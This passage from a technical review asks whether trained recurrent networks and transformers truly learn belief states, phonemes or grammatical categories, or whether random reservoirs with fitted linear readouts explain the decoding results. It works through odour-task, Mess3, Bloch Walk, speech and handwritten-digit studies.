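The researchers also varied the number of units from 2 to 100. Two units were enough to estimate value accurately, although a linear map from two numbers can reproduce very little of a 25-dimensional belief. A network can therefore predict reward well without representing the full belief. The match with beliefs improved as the networks grew, but the untrained networks' scores also rose with size, so better decoding from a larger network does not by itself show that it learned more.

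### How long an event lasts in the network

The third analysis compared the dynamics of the trained networks with those of the belief update. An observer who believes they are waiting for the next odour keeps that belief while no odour or reward arrives, so it is a fixed point of the update. Nearly all the trained networks had a single fixed point, which corresponded to the same waiting period. Two of the Task 1 networks had a second fixed point for the period between odour and reward.

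Hennig and colleagues started each network at its fixed point, gave it one odour, and then gave no further input. They defined "odour memory" as the number of steps until the squared distance from the fixed point fell below 0.001, and measured "reward memory" in the same way. In Task 2, the belief returns to rest about 15 steps after an odour, once the last possible reward time has passed. After a reward, it returns in about 10 steps, the minimum wait for another odour. They summarised each network by its odour memory minus its reward memory, which should be positive.

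It was positive for every trained network in both tasks. If training had no effect on the sign, all 12 networks would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. The Task 1 networks also had longer odour memories than every Task 2 network. This is expected because Task 1 never omits the reward during training, so the networks aren't trained to return to rest at step 15. The difference between tasks is strong evidence of learning, since the networks had the same architecture and distribution of starting weights.

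### A reservoir with adjustable gain

The untrained networks were a weak control for the decoding results because their memory is short. With PyTorch's default weights, a GRU's gates start near one half. By a rough calculation, even the slowest-fading component of its activity keeps only about 65 per cent of its size at each step, which leaves about 0.2 per cent after 14 steps. To prevent overfitting, the researchers added noise to each unit before fitting any readout. This noise was 5 per cent of the unit's usual variation, which is enough to hide what remains of that component.

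Hennig and colleagues therefore built a reservoir version for Task 2. It was also a GRU with 50 units, but its recurrent weights were a random orthogonal matrix (one that preserves vector lengths) multiplied by a gain. They built 12 such networks at each of several gains and trained only the value readout.

Over a range of gains, the reservoirs estimated value nearly as well as the trained networks and reproduced the dopamine pattern. Linear readouts could also recover the beliefs and the true hidden states from the reservoirs' activity. In the best-performing reservoirs, which had a gain of 1.9, activity took about 200 steps to settle after an odour, compared with 15 for the beliefs. It took about as long to settle after a reward, and the average difference between the two settling times was zero.

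A short calculation shows where the 200 steps come from. With no input and all biases at zero, the network rests at zero with its gates at exactly one half. A GRU's next state is then half its old state plus half a new candidate state. For small activity $h$, the candidate is about $\tfrac{1}{2} g Q h$, where $g$ is the gain and $Q$ the orthogonal matrix, because the other gate halves the recurrent input. So

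$$h_t \approx \left(\tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{4}\, g\, Q\right) h_{t-1}.$$

The eigenvalues of $Q$ have absolute value 1, so the slowest component keeps at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} g$ of its size per step. At a gain of 2 this fraction reaches 1, and the resting state becomes unstable. At a gain of 1.9 the fraction is 0.975, and a squared distance that starts between 1 and 10 takes 136 to 182 steps to fall below 0.001. So the best reservoirs were just short of instability. This calculation assumes that each gate has its own orthogonal matrix, but the estimated time is close to the reported one.

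### Why a refitted readout can match so many targets

Hennig and colleagues attribute the reservoirs' success to a known property of echo state networks: with enough units, a random network and a learned readout can match almost any target signal. The two odour tasks show how this works because their beliefs are simple. Each belief consists of 25 probabilities, but it depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a reward and how many steps ago it happened. Only 25 different belief vectors occur, 14 after an odour and 11 after a reward.

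Suppose that a random network has also forgotten everything before the last event. It then passes through 25 matching hidden states. Write these as the columns of a $50 \times 25$ matrix $Z$, and the belief vectors as the columns of a $25 \times 25$ matrix $B$. If no column of $Z$ is a combination of the others, which is the usual case with random weights, the readout

$$W = B\,(Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top$$

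satisfies $WZ = B$ exactly. Nothing in this formula uses the fact that $B$ contains beliefs. Someone could shuffle the 25 belief vectors, or replace them with arbitrary numbers, and still find a perfect readout.

In practice, noise and interference limit the match. Noise blurs hidden states that lie very close together, as they do late in the delay in a network with a short memory. Raising the gain keeps these states apart but also preserves traces of earlier trials. A trial lasts about 28 steps, so a network that takes 200 steps to settle still carries traces of roughly seven trials, whereas the belief retains only the last event. The readout has to cancel these traces, and extra units make this easier.

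There is a general limit on this flexibility. *Innovation Capacity of Dynamical Learning Systems* (2026) defines a network's capacity for a target as the share of the target's variance that the best linear readout explains. For a set of uncorrelated targets $y_1, y_2, \dots$ that depend on the input history, the capacities $C(y_i)$ of a network with $H$ units obey

$$\sum_i C(y_i) \le H,$$

a bound that *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) also states. Fifty units can therefore match at most 50 uncorrelated targets perfectly. That leaves plenty of room for 25 beliefs but very little for every possible function of a long history.

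A successful readout from a trained network therefore shows that the network retains the relevant history in a form that a linear map can use. To attribute this to training, a researcher has to compare the score with that of a random network of the same size, at its best gain and with the same noise. The scores of 0.38 and 0.41 came from networks with default weights, so the gap between them and 0.61 and 0.67 overstates the improvement that requires learned recurrent weights.

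### How much the dynamical test shows

The comparison of odour and reward memory is harder for a random network to pass, partly because of how the researchers built the random networks. In Task 2, both events are pulses of size 1, and their input weights come from the same distribution. Swapping the labels "odour" and "reward" would leave that distribution unchanged, so the expected difference in memory is zero at any gain. The reservoirs' average difference of zero therefore follows from their construction, which favoured neither event.

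Strengthening one input would break this symmetry. Doubling the odour weights of a reservoir with a gain of 1.9 would make the odour push the state about twice as far from rest. The squared distance would be four times as large and, by the calculation above, would take about 27 more steps to fade. This network would pass the test without any learned recurrent weights. A positive difference therefore shows only that the network responds differently to the two events, not that it updates beliefs. The two-unit networks also passed the test, even though their hidden states encoded beliefs poorly.

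The figure of 200 steps also depends on the researchers' choice of threshold and gain. The threshold of 0.001 is an absolute distance, so networks with small activity tend to reach it sooner. At a gain of 1.9, which worked best for estimating value, a threshold ten times smaller would add about 45 steps. By the same calculation, a gain near 1.2 would give a settling time of about 15 steps, the same as for the beliefs.

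In a reservoir with that gain, the memory of the odour would shrink to about 4 per cent by step 14, less than the added noise. Activity near a single resting state fades gradually, so a random network that returns to rest by step 15 has lost most of the information well before then. The belief, by contrast, stays far from rest for 14 steps and then returns at once. A better test would therefore require a readable belief late in the delay and a return to rest soon after it, both at the same gain. The trained Task 2 networks largely met both requirements, although their activity moved towards rest gradually during the delay.

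The gain sweep also covered only one task, and the reservoirs differed from the trained networks in initialization as well as training. The reservoirs had zero biases, larger input weights and orthogonal recurrent weights, whereas the trained networks started from PyTorch's defaults. Training networks from the same starting weights as the best reservoirs would separate the effect of learning from that of the initial weights.

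A third task, based on an experiment by Babayan and colleagues (2018), shows why the number of fixed points is not a reliable substitute. Rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, which could alternate or repeat, and the network had to infer the current block. Exact beliefs have a separate fixed point for each type of block. The example network seemed to have two as well, but after a long enough wait its activity drifted from one to the other, so only one was a true fixed point. The two states stayed apart for as long as the longest wait in the training data, which was all the task required.

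### Later tests of the same idea

Later studies have mostly measured value, behaviour or decoding, so the evidence for the result on settling times still comes largely from the original experiments. The finding that random recurrent weights can be good enough has held up on much harder problems. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent weights of agents that had to act on incomplete observations. On 18 memory tasks, agents with a frozen linear recurrent unit, a network whose state updates linearly, earned an average return of 0.464, compared with 0.458 when its weights were trained. Frozen GRUs reached 89 per cent of the return of trained ones. In simulated robot control with either positions or velocities hidden, frozen linear recurrent units and GRUs reached 95 and 92 per cent of the return of their trained versions.

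These agents learned more than a linear readout, because their nonlinear output layers and a small "mixer" layer after each frozen recurrent unit were also trained. Freezing the mixers too lowered the linear unit's average from 0.464 to 0.392. Wang and colleagues note that in earlier work, agents with frozen recurrent networks failed on counting tasks. Still, good performance under uncertainty is not enough to show that an agent has learned to compute beliefs in its recurrent weights.

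Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, reported less favourable results for random networks. They simulated simpler versions of the two odour tasks, with a reward two or four steps after the cue and, in one version, no reward on 40 per cent of trials. Networks of 12 units that learned their recurrent weights reproduced the expected contrast in prediction errors, but untrained networks with a learned readout reproduced it less well. In a plain cue-and-reward task, the trained networks also estimated value better than the untrained ones at every size from 5 to 40 units.

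This is consistent with the gain sweep, because the random networks in these simulations did not have a tuned gain. Their recurrent weights came from a standard normal distribution regardless of the network's size. The spectral radius of such a matrix is about $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ units, and the squashing function has a slope of at most one quarter, so the effective gain is about $\sqrt{n}/4$. The gain reaches 1 at 16 units, and larger networks can stay active on their own. That fits the researchers' observation that the same cue evoked different activity from trial to trial, and that the untrained networks got somewhat worse beyond 15 or 20 units. In a variant of the model that allowed only non-negative activity, shuffled copies of the trained weights did better than fresh random weights but worse than the trained originals, so part of the random networks' disadvantage there came from the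 distribution of their weights.

A reservoir does fail for some beliefs, however. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (Schwarcz, 2026) introduces a task in which several hidden variables jointly determine each observation. For example, if a signal is likely when two variables match and unlikely when they differ, it gives no information about either variable alone but a good deal about the pair. An ideal observer keeps a probability for every combination, whereas a "naive" one keeps a separate belief about each variable and loses this information.

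Schwarcz trained an LSTM and an echo state network to reproduce the ideal observer's belief about one variable. The LSTM reached the ideal accuracy, but the echo state network levelled off at the accuracy of the naive observer, even when the two networks had the same number of trainable parameters. The gap disappeared when the task had only a single variable, in which case the two observers agree. The capacity limit is a likely reason for the gap, because tracking interactions requires many nonlinear functions of a long history, and a reservoir of ordinary size has too few units to compute them all. In a task like this, decoding the ideal belief would be much better evidence of learned recurrent weights than it is in the odour tasks. But Schwarcz trained the networks directly on the beliefs and gave them the rules of interaction as input, so the experiment does not show that training on reward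 would produce the same result.

Another way to detect learning is to check what information a network loses during training. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions. During training, the hidden states came to carry more information about beliefs relevant to the task and less about irrelevant ones. A longer memory would tend to preserve both kinds, so it does not easily explain the loss. The loss is therefore better evidence of learning than the gain in information about relevant beliefs.

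Two further studies from the group behind the 2023 paper extend its approach to new experiments. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards without a preceding odour, which weakened the dopamine response to the odour. Networks trained to estimate value reproduced this effect, and a linear readout recovered beliefs better from larger networks. Given the 2023 results from untrained networks, the same improvement with size would be expected without training.

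In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues tested more directly where the knowledge resides. They trained networks to learn which of two odours predicted a reward, and in one version of the task the odours repeatedly swapped roles. They then froze all the weights. Networks that had seen many swaps could still adjust their value estimates after a new one, while networks trained on a fixed pairing could not. This shows that the first group had learned to track the current pairing in their hidden states. Their activity between trials also followed the value estimates more closely than it had early in training.

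Even a learned representation that resembles a belief may be something else. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that to choose good actions, a network needs only the gradient of value, which is how value changes with each variable of the environment. They trained agents to stabilise a simulated oscillator and tried to decode this gradient from the hidden states. As a baseline, a linear map from the oscillator's true state alone explained 0.87 of the gradient's variance. A GRU trained on reward also scored 0.87, so its hidden state gave no evidence of encoding the gradient beyond what tracking the oscillator would provide. Most of the other network types did no better. In the odour tasks, the corresponding baseline would be a clock that records the last event and the time since then. In Task 1 such a clock reproduces the beliefs perfectly, because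 the task's hidden state is never uncertain.

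## Belief geometry in networks trained to predict the next symbol

The odour tasks of the previous section have only 25 distinct beliefs, few enough for a readout to match them one by one. Other processes have infinitely many, which makes them a harder test for a random network. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks to predict the next symbol of four such processes and then looked for the beliefs in the networks' activations.

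They claim that a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) takes the activations after any sequence $w$ to the belief state after $w$:

$$\eta(w) \approx L\,a(w) + c.$$

An affine map can rotate, stretch or flatten a figure but cannot bend it. The beliefs form a figure that the paper calls the belief geometry. If the claim holds, the activations contain a stretched copy of the whole figure. The researchers conclude that training creates this copy, because untrained networks fit the beliefs much worse.

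### Four processes

*Mess3* has three states and three letters, a, b and c. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85, or either of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. A belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal.

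A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate the four-symbol process *Bloch Walk*, but no model with a finite number of hidden states can. The sequences are ordinary data, and an observer can predict them by tracking a point in a disc, which each symbol pushes in one of four directions. This point plays the role of the belief, even though it isn't a list of probabilities, because the probabilities of all future sequences depend on it linearly.

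*FRDN* has two symbols and needs a three-level quantum memory. *Moon* has three symbols, and no finite classical or quantum memory can generate it, although three numbers are enough to track it. In the paper's update matrices for both, the symbol a erases the effect of all earlier symbols. The FRDN belief then depends only on how many b's have followed, and the Moon belief only on how many b's and c's. Sequences of up to eight symbols therefore give at most 16 distinct FRDN beliefs, fewer than in the odour tasks.

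### The regression and its errors

The recurrent networks were plain tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with four stacked layers of 64 units. They trained on sequences of eight symbols. For every possible sequence up to that length, the researchers joined the activations of all four layers into a list of 256 numbers. They then chose $L$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\sum_w p_w\,\lVert L\,a(w) + c - \eta(w)\rVert^2,$$

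where $p_w$ is the probability of the sequence, so common sequences count for more. To stabilise the fit, they ignored directions in which the activations hardly vary, and set the threshold by cross-validation. The reported error is the square root of the sum.

| Process | Fit | Plain tanh | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | trained | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Mess3 | untrained | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
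| Bloch Walk | trained | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Bloch Walk | untrained | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| Bloch Walk | trained, to classical approximation | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| FRDN | trained | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FRDN | untrained | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| FRDN | trained, to classical approximation | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Moon | trained | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Moon | untrained | 0.097 | 0.040 | 0.058 |
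| Moon | trained, to classical approximation | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.038 |

The untrained error is more than ten times the trained error throughout. These ratios are safer evidence than the errors themselves, whose absolute sizes are harder to interpret. After a single letter, the Mess3 belief is already 0.63 from the centre of the triangle, and it moves further out on average with longer histories. By the paper's formula, an error of 0.036 would leave only about 0.3 per cent of the variance unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with the "amorphous clouds" that the paper describes for an untrained transformer on Bloch Walk.

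The classical approximation is a Markov model that keeps only the last three symbols. For Bloch Walk it has 64 states, one for each combination, and once three symbols have arrived its belief marks which combination came last. The trained networks fit these beliefs poorly, and Riechers and colleagues infer that the networks have not learned a classical shortcut. But the poor fit does not rule out a short memory, because a linear network that stored the last three symbols perfectly would also fit these beliefs poorly. Its state is a sum of one contribution per symbol, which gives a readout at most ten independent patterns to combine, counting the constant, and marking 64 combinations takes 64.

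### How the random networks were built

The random control is the same set of networks before training, with the regression fitted again. The paper does not report varying the scale of the random weights, and it gives a single random seed. The experiments used PyTorch, and the paper mentions no special initialisation. With PyTorch's defaults, the recurrent weights of each plain layer would have a spectral radius of about 0.58.

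A short memory matters less here than in the odour tasks, because the sequences are short and the researchers added no noise. But the small weights also keep the units' activity low. By a rough calculation, a typical unit in the first layer of the plain network has an activity of about 0.15 in magnitude, where tanh differs from a straight line by less than 1 per cent. The untrained network is therefore almost linear, whereas the belief update is nonlinear. Larger random weights would push the units into the curved part of tanh and give the readout more nonlinear features to use, so a sweep over the scale of the weights would have made a stronger control.

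### Two histories with the same ending

Mess3 shows how much of the geometry to expect from an untrained network. After the letter $x$, the belief in state $i$ becomes

$$\eta'(i) \propto P(x \mid i)\,\bigl(0.05 + 0.85\,\eta(i)\bigr),$$

where $P(x \mid i)$ is 0.85 if $x$ is the state's own letter and 0.075 otherwise. Start with equal probabilities and compare a history that begins with a and one that begins with b, when both continue with c's. The beliefs list the states in the order a, b, c.

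| Histories | First belief | Second belief | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.075, 0.850, 0.075 | 1.10 |
| ac and bc | 0.355, 0.052, 0.593 | 0.052, 0.355, 0.593 | 0.43 |
| acc and bcc | 0.052, 0.014, 0.934 | 0.014, 0.052, 0.934 | 0.054 |
| accc and bccc | 0.010, 0.006, 0.984 | 0.006, 0.010, 0.984 | 0.005 |

Histories with the same recent letters lead to nearby points in the belief triangle, because each new letter adds evidence and the influence of the process's earlier states gradually fades. A contracting random network also maps these histories to nearby states, by the bound in the section on clusters. A plot of the network's states coloured by belief will therefore look orderly before training.

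A linear network's readout can only add up separate contributions from each past letter, so its best possible match to the beliefs can be calculated. The best such sum explains 99.9 per cent of the variance of Mess3 beliefs after two letters and 97 per cent after three. A random linear network with enough units could reach both figures with only its readout fitted to Mess3. After three letters its error would be about 0.12, larger than the 0.036 reported for the untrained plain network. Either the units' slight nonlinearity makes the regression much more accurate, or the paper's errors are on a different scale from its formula.

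Bloch Walk is a much harder test for such a network. The symbol 0 moves the point to 0.27 along one axis. If the next symbol moves it along the other axis, the first coordinate changes to −0.26, and if the next symbol is another 0, it grows to 0.51. The effect of the earlier symbol nearly averages out, so a sum of separate contributions explains only 53 per cent of the variance after two symbols. A good fit to Bloch Walk is therefore stronger evidence of an effect of training than an equally good fit to Mess3.

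The linear network also fails in a particular way on Mess3. Suppose $W$ is its recurrent matrix and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the input weights for the letters a and b. After $k$ shared letters, the two histories differ by

$$W^k(u_a - u_b),$$

whatever the shared letters were. The distance between beliefs depends strongly on them. It is 0.054 between acc and bcc but 0.39 between aca and bca. In aca, the second a suggests that the process was in state a all along and that the c was a stray letter, so the first letter still matters. In bca the evidence is more mixed. No linear readout from a linear network can reproduce both distances, however large the network is.

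### Reservoirs on a large set of automata

Nor do beliefs always converge. In the Even Process, 1s come in runs of even length between 0s. After a 0 and an even number of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while after an odd number it must be 1. The histories 0111 and 01111 share their last three symbols but give different predictions, and the same is true for runs of any length. A contracting network eventually merges such histories. A single unit with the rule

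$$h_{t+1} = x_t\,(1 - h_t)$$

keeps them apart, because every 1 flips its state and every 0 resets it.

This process comes from an earlier study, Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, which compared how well learned and random recurrent weights support prediction. They used automata with up to four states that emit 0s and 1s at random, where the current state and the emitted symbol determine the next state. Four-state automata alone have 1,338 different layouts. For each automaton, they generated 5,000 symbols, trained three models on the first half and tested them on the second: a logistic regression on the last few symbols, a reservoir with a trained logistic readout, and a fully trained LSTM. They scaled the reservoir's random weights to be near the edge of chaos, which the 2025 paper does not report doing for its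 random networks.

On average, predictive accuracy fell short of the best possible by 6.5 per cent for the regression, 4.0 per cent for the reservoirs and 3.9 per cent for the LSTMs. Training the recurrent weights therefore made almost no difference on a typical automaton, but it made more difference on the hardest ones. With the best size chosen for each method, the worst shortfalls were 27.3 per cent for the regression, 9.7 per cent for the reservoirs and 4.6 per cent for the LSTMs.

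However, accuracy measures only whether the symbol the network rated more likely was correct, so a network can score well with a poor estimate of the probabilities. Long runs are also rare in the Even Process, since each further pair of 1s halves the probability of a run. Errors in tracking the count late in a run therefore have little effect on accuracy. The small average difference shows that good prediction is weak evidence of learned recurrent weights, but the study did not measure whether reservoirs contain the exact belief geometry.

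### What would go beyond the untrained expectation

Exact distances between beliefs might distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, because a fading memory reproduces them only roughly. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between the corresponding points decoded from the activations. In trained LSTMs and transformers, the angles matched with $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00. They didn't make this comparison for untrained networks, so it is unclear how much worse the match would be. Pairs of sequences such as aca and bca would be the most informative, because a linear memory has to misplace them.

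A fractal alone is weaker evidence than a fractal with the right details, since contracting random networks produce fractals too. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, tracked these details through training in 16 small transformers that learned Mess3. Over 10 million training steps, the error of a linear readout of the beliefs fell roughly as a power of the number of steps, and the decoded fractal became steadily sharper. A random start can't explain this long improvement. In a single run of 100 million steps, however, the error later rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a representation slightly different from the exact beliefs. Transformers have no recurrent state, so it is not yet known whether recurrent networks follow the same course.

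A low readout error means more when the readout has fewer activations to combine. A Mess3 belief has two free coordinates, and the 2025 regression could build them from 256 activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed that low error can mislead even with 64. They took a transformer trained on Mess3 and fitted two linear readouts, one by ordinary least squares and one with a penalty on large weights. Least squares gave the lower mean squared error, 0.0001 against 0.004. But it relied on directions in which the activations barely varied, and when they moved the activations along those directions, the network's predictions did not change as the new belief required. The prediction error was 0.214, compared with 0.002 for the penalised readout.

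The threshold in the 2025 regression could be low enough to include low-variance directions in both trained and untrained networks. A fairer comparison would use few units, or penalise both readouts equally, and report how the error grows as the penalty rises. If the belief is encoded in high-variance directions of a trained network but only in low-variance directions of a random one, that difference would be evidence of learning even where both errors are small.

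### Controls on the readout

More recent work studies large language models, mostly with controls for the readout instead of the weights. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six models with long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and decoded the beliefs from the activations, with peak $R^2$ values from 0.83 to 0.99. The fit almost vanished when they shuffled the beliefs among the activations or used random beliefs instead.

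They also tested whether the readout recovered anything beyond the probabilities of the next symbol. For Mess3 it can't, because each determines the other. With the parameters of the 2025 paper,

$$P(\text{next letter is a}) = 0.114 + 0.659\,\eta(a),$$

and likewise for b and c. The same holds for Bloch Walk, where the four next-symbol probabilities fix the point in the disc. Success on these two processes therefore doesn't distinguish a network that tracks beliefs from one that represents only its next prediction. FRDN does make the distinction, because its two symbols give a single free probability and its belief has more dimensions than that. So do three of the four families of models in the 2026 study, and there Balcells and colleagues could decode more about the beliefs than the next-symbol probabilities alone would allow.

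A third kind of control tests whether groups of features assembled at random form the same shape. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity forms a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The search found 13 candidates, but three random groups passed the same geometric screening. Levinson therefore required the position inside the shape to predict the next word better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of the random groups did.

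*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a shuffling test like the one above, which permutes the beliefs in the training data, refits the readout and scores it on intact data. This test detects a readout flexible enough to fit anything, but it can't show that training created the geometry. An untrained network's activations also depend on the input history, and shuffling breaks their link to the beliefs just as thoroughly. On Mess3, a random linear network would pass easily, with 97 per cent of the variance explained after three letters and almost none after shuffling.

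## Speech and delayed comparison: random reservoirs against trained recurrent weights

For the simulated processes in the previous section, researchers know the exact beliefs that an ideal network would represent. Speech and text have no such standard, so researchers test whether hidden states encode linguistic categories, such as parts of speech or phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another). The main studies of this kind date from 2018 to 2020, and transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language and speech systems. The studies' conclusions about random recurrent weights depended heavily on the measure used, as did those of an older comparison with recordings from monkeys.

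### Grammar in untrained LSTMs

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs on several tasks, including predicting the next word, translating into German and copying the input. They then froze the weights and trained a small classifier to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden state at that word. A harder version used 1,327 "supertags", which also specify how a word combines with its neighbours. They tested two untrained LSTMs in the same way.

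| Labelled sentences | Test | Best trained LSTM | Best untrained LSTM | Most common tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 50,000) | parts of speech | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| All (about 50,000) | supertags | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| 10 per cent | parts of speech | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 10 per cent | supertags | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| 1 per cent | parts of speech | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
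| 1 per cent | supertags | 83.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

With all the labels, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. It beat every network trained to copy its input. On supertags it also narrowly beat the networks trained to predict the next word from left to right, probably because it read each sentence in both directions. With 1 per cent of the labels, it fell below a baseline that ignores context.

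Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier trained on many labelled examples was recovering the neighbouring words from the random hidden state and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they trained classifiers to predict the neighbouring words, and these did better with the untrained LSTMs' hidden states than with those of any trained LSTM.

The starting weights help to explain this. They came from a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1, which for 500 units gives a spectral radius of about 1.3, more than twice PyTorch's default. A calculation like the one for GRUs in the section on belief states shows that the slowest-fading component of the hidden state keeps about 82 per cent of its size from one word to the next, so the last few words remain easy to decode from that state.

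Training therefore left the LSTMs with less information about the exact surrounding words. It also arranged their hidden states by grammatical category, so a classifier could learn from few examples. A comparison that used only the full set of labels would have missed most of this difference.

### Phonemes and the choice of method

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, made the same comparison for speech, using trained and untrained versions of three models. Several earlier studies had decoded phonemes from speech networks without testing untrained versions. The first model learned to match spoken captions with photographs and had four GRU layers of 2,048 units each. The second had a similar recurrent encoder but learned to transcribe the captions, and got 24.4 per cent of words wrong. The third was a transformer that transcribed audiobooks and got 2.6 per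 cent of words wrong on clear recordings.

One of the two analyses used a linear classifier to predict phonemes from the activations. The other was representational similarity analysis, which needs no classifier. It measures how similar the activations are for pairs of stimuli and how similar their phonemes are, then correlates the two sets of similarities.

Each method came in a local and a global form. The local classifier named the phoneme at a single time step, and the local similarity analysis recorded only whether two time steps had the same phoneme. For the global forms, the researchers first averaged the activations over a whole utterance, either equally or with learned weights. The global classifier then predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance. The global similarity analysis compared whole transcriptions $a$ and $b$ by

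$$\text{sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits that turn } a \text{ into } b}{\text{length of the longer transcription}}.$$

| Analysis | Trained against untrained, recurrent models | Trained against untrained, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Local classifier | small gap | large gap |
| Local similarity | low scores, little gap | low scores, little gap |
| Global classifier | large gap | large gap |
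| Global similarity | large gap | large gap |

In the global analyses, the trained and untrained scores diverge from the first recurrent layers onward, which suggests that training substantially affected how the recurrent models encode phonemes. Someone who ran only the local classifier, the usual choice at the time, would have concluded that training had hardly any effect on phoneme encoding in the same networks.

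The local classifier did well on random recurrent layers because each layer mixes the current sound with the preceding ones. A phoneme is easier to identify from a short stretch of sound than from a single instant, and stacking random layers adds context, so the scores of the untrained recurrent models rose with depth. The untrained transformer's scores stayed flat because its layers combine all time steps, and with random weights, nearby steps have no more influence than distant ones.

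Chrupała and colleagues explain the low global scores of random recurrent networks by noting that averaging brings their activations close to zero. The linear approximation from the first section suggests a further reason. Suppose a random layer is roughly linear, as small starting weights tend to make it. Over an utterance much longer than the layer's memory, the average state is then

$$\bar h \approx (I - W)^{-1} U \bar x,$$

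where $\bar x$ is the average input. In the captioning model, the input to the first recurrent layer has 64 channels. However many units the layer has, its averaged state is then a fixed linear transformation of 64 numbers, and all the local context that helped the local classifier has cancelled out. A trained network can avoid this by being nonlinear. If a unit responds strongly to one phoneme and stays silent otherwise, its average shows how often the phoneme occurred.

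The global methods are thus a good test for learned nonlinear features, but they put a random network at a disadvantage by discarding the recent context it retains. The local classifier favors a random network, because any network that keeps recent sounds scores better on it. Chrupała and colleagues recommend using more than one method and always including an untrained model. They repeated the trainable analyses from three random starting points, but these repeats varied only the classifier or the averaging weights, so they do not show how much scores differ between random speech models.

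They also checked whether visual similarity between photographs could explain the captioning model's results. Captions of similar photographs tend to contain similar words, so the activations of a network that represented only the photographs' content would still predict phoneme similarity to some extent. In the upper recurrent layers, the activations predicted phoneme similarity well beyond what visual similarity could account for.

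### Writing down spoken digits

Decoding experiments leave open what trained recurrent weights contribute to a network's behaviour. Goudar and Buonomano (2018) tested this in *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks* by training a network to receive a recording of a spoken digit through 12 frequency channels and then write the digit. Starting 300 milliseconds after the recording ended, three linear readouts controlled a pen. Two set its position and the third set whether it touched the paper. The network had no input during the writing, so its own activity had to store the digit and produce the strokes.

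Each unit's state $x_i$ followed

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\tanh(x_j) + \text{input} + \text{noise},$$

with $\tau = 25$ milliseconds. The random starting weights had a gain of 1.6, well inside the chaotic range for a network without input.

Goudar and Buonomano took their training targets from the random network itself, by playing it one template recording of each digit before training and saving the resulting trajectory. They then adjusted the recurrent weights so that other recordings of the digit would produce the same trajectory, stretched or compressed to match each recording's length. Every training run began from a random state and included noise, so the network's activity kept departing from the target and the adjustments trained it to return. After training the recurrent weights, they trained the readouts to draw.

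In the reservoir, small differences between two recordings of "six" persisted while the sound played, and grew once it stopped and chaotic activity dominated. In the trained network, the trajectories for "six" stayed together in what the researchers call a hypertube, which narrowed further during the writing. Trajectories for different digits remained far apart.

Training during the listening phase reduced the distance between recordings of the same digit. It did not increase the distance between different digits, which were already separated in the chaotic network that supplied the targets.

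The main test used networks of 4,000 units and 410 recordings not used in training, including some from two new speakers. A separate image classifier recognised the correct digit in 98.7 per cent of cases when fully trained networks produced the handwriting, but in only 20 per cent for reservoirs with trained readouts, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Networks with recurrent weights trained only on the writing phase reached 71 per cent.

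This third group shows that about two thirds of the improvement over the reservoir required no training on the sounds. It separates the two phases imperfectly, though, because the same recurrent weights operate in both. Training them to write also brought the listening trajectories for a given digit closer together.

Goudar and Buonomano tested the stability of the trained trajectories with 25-millisecond pulses of strong noise. In one example, a pulse knocked the pen off its path early in writing a 3, but the pen soon returned and finished the digit. Across all digits, accuracy fell gradually as the pulses grew. Pulses during listening did less damage, since the incoming sound helped pull the state back. The recovery during writing is stronger evidence of stability, because the recurrent weights had to correct the state on their own.

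### How much depends on a chaotic reservoir

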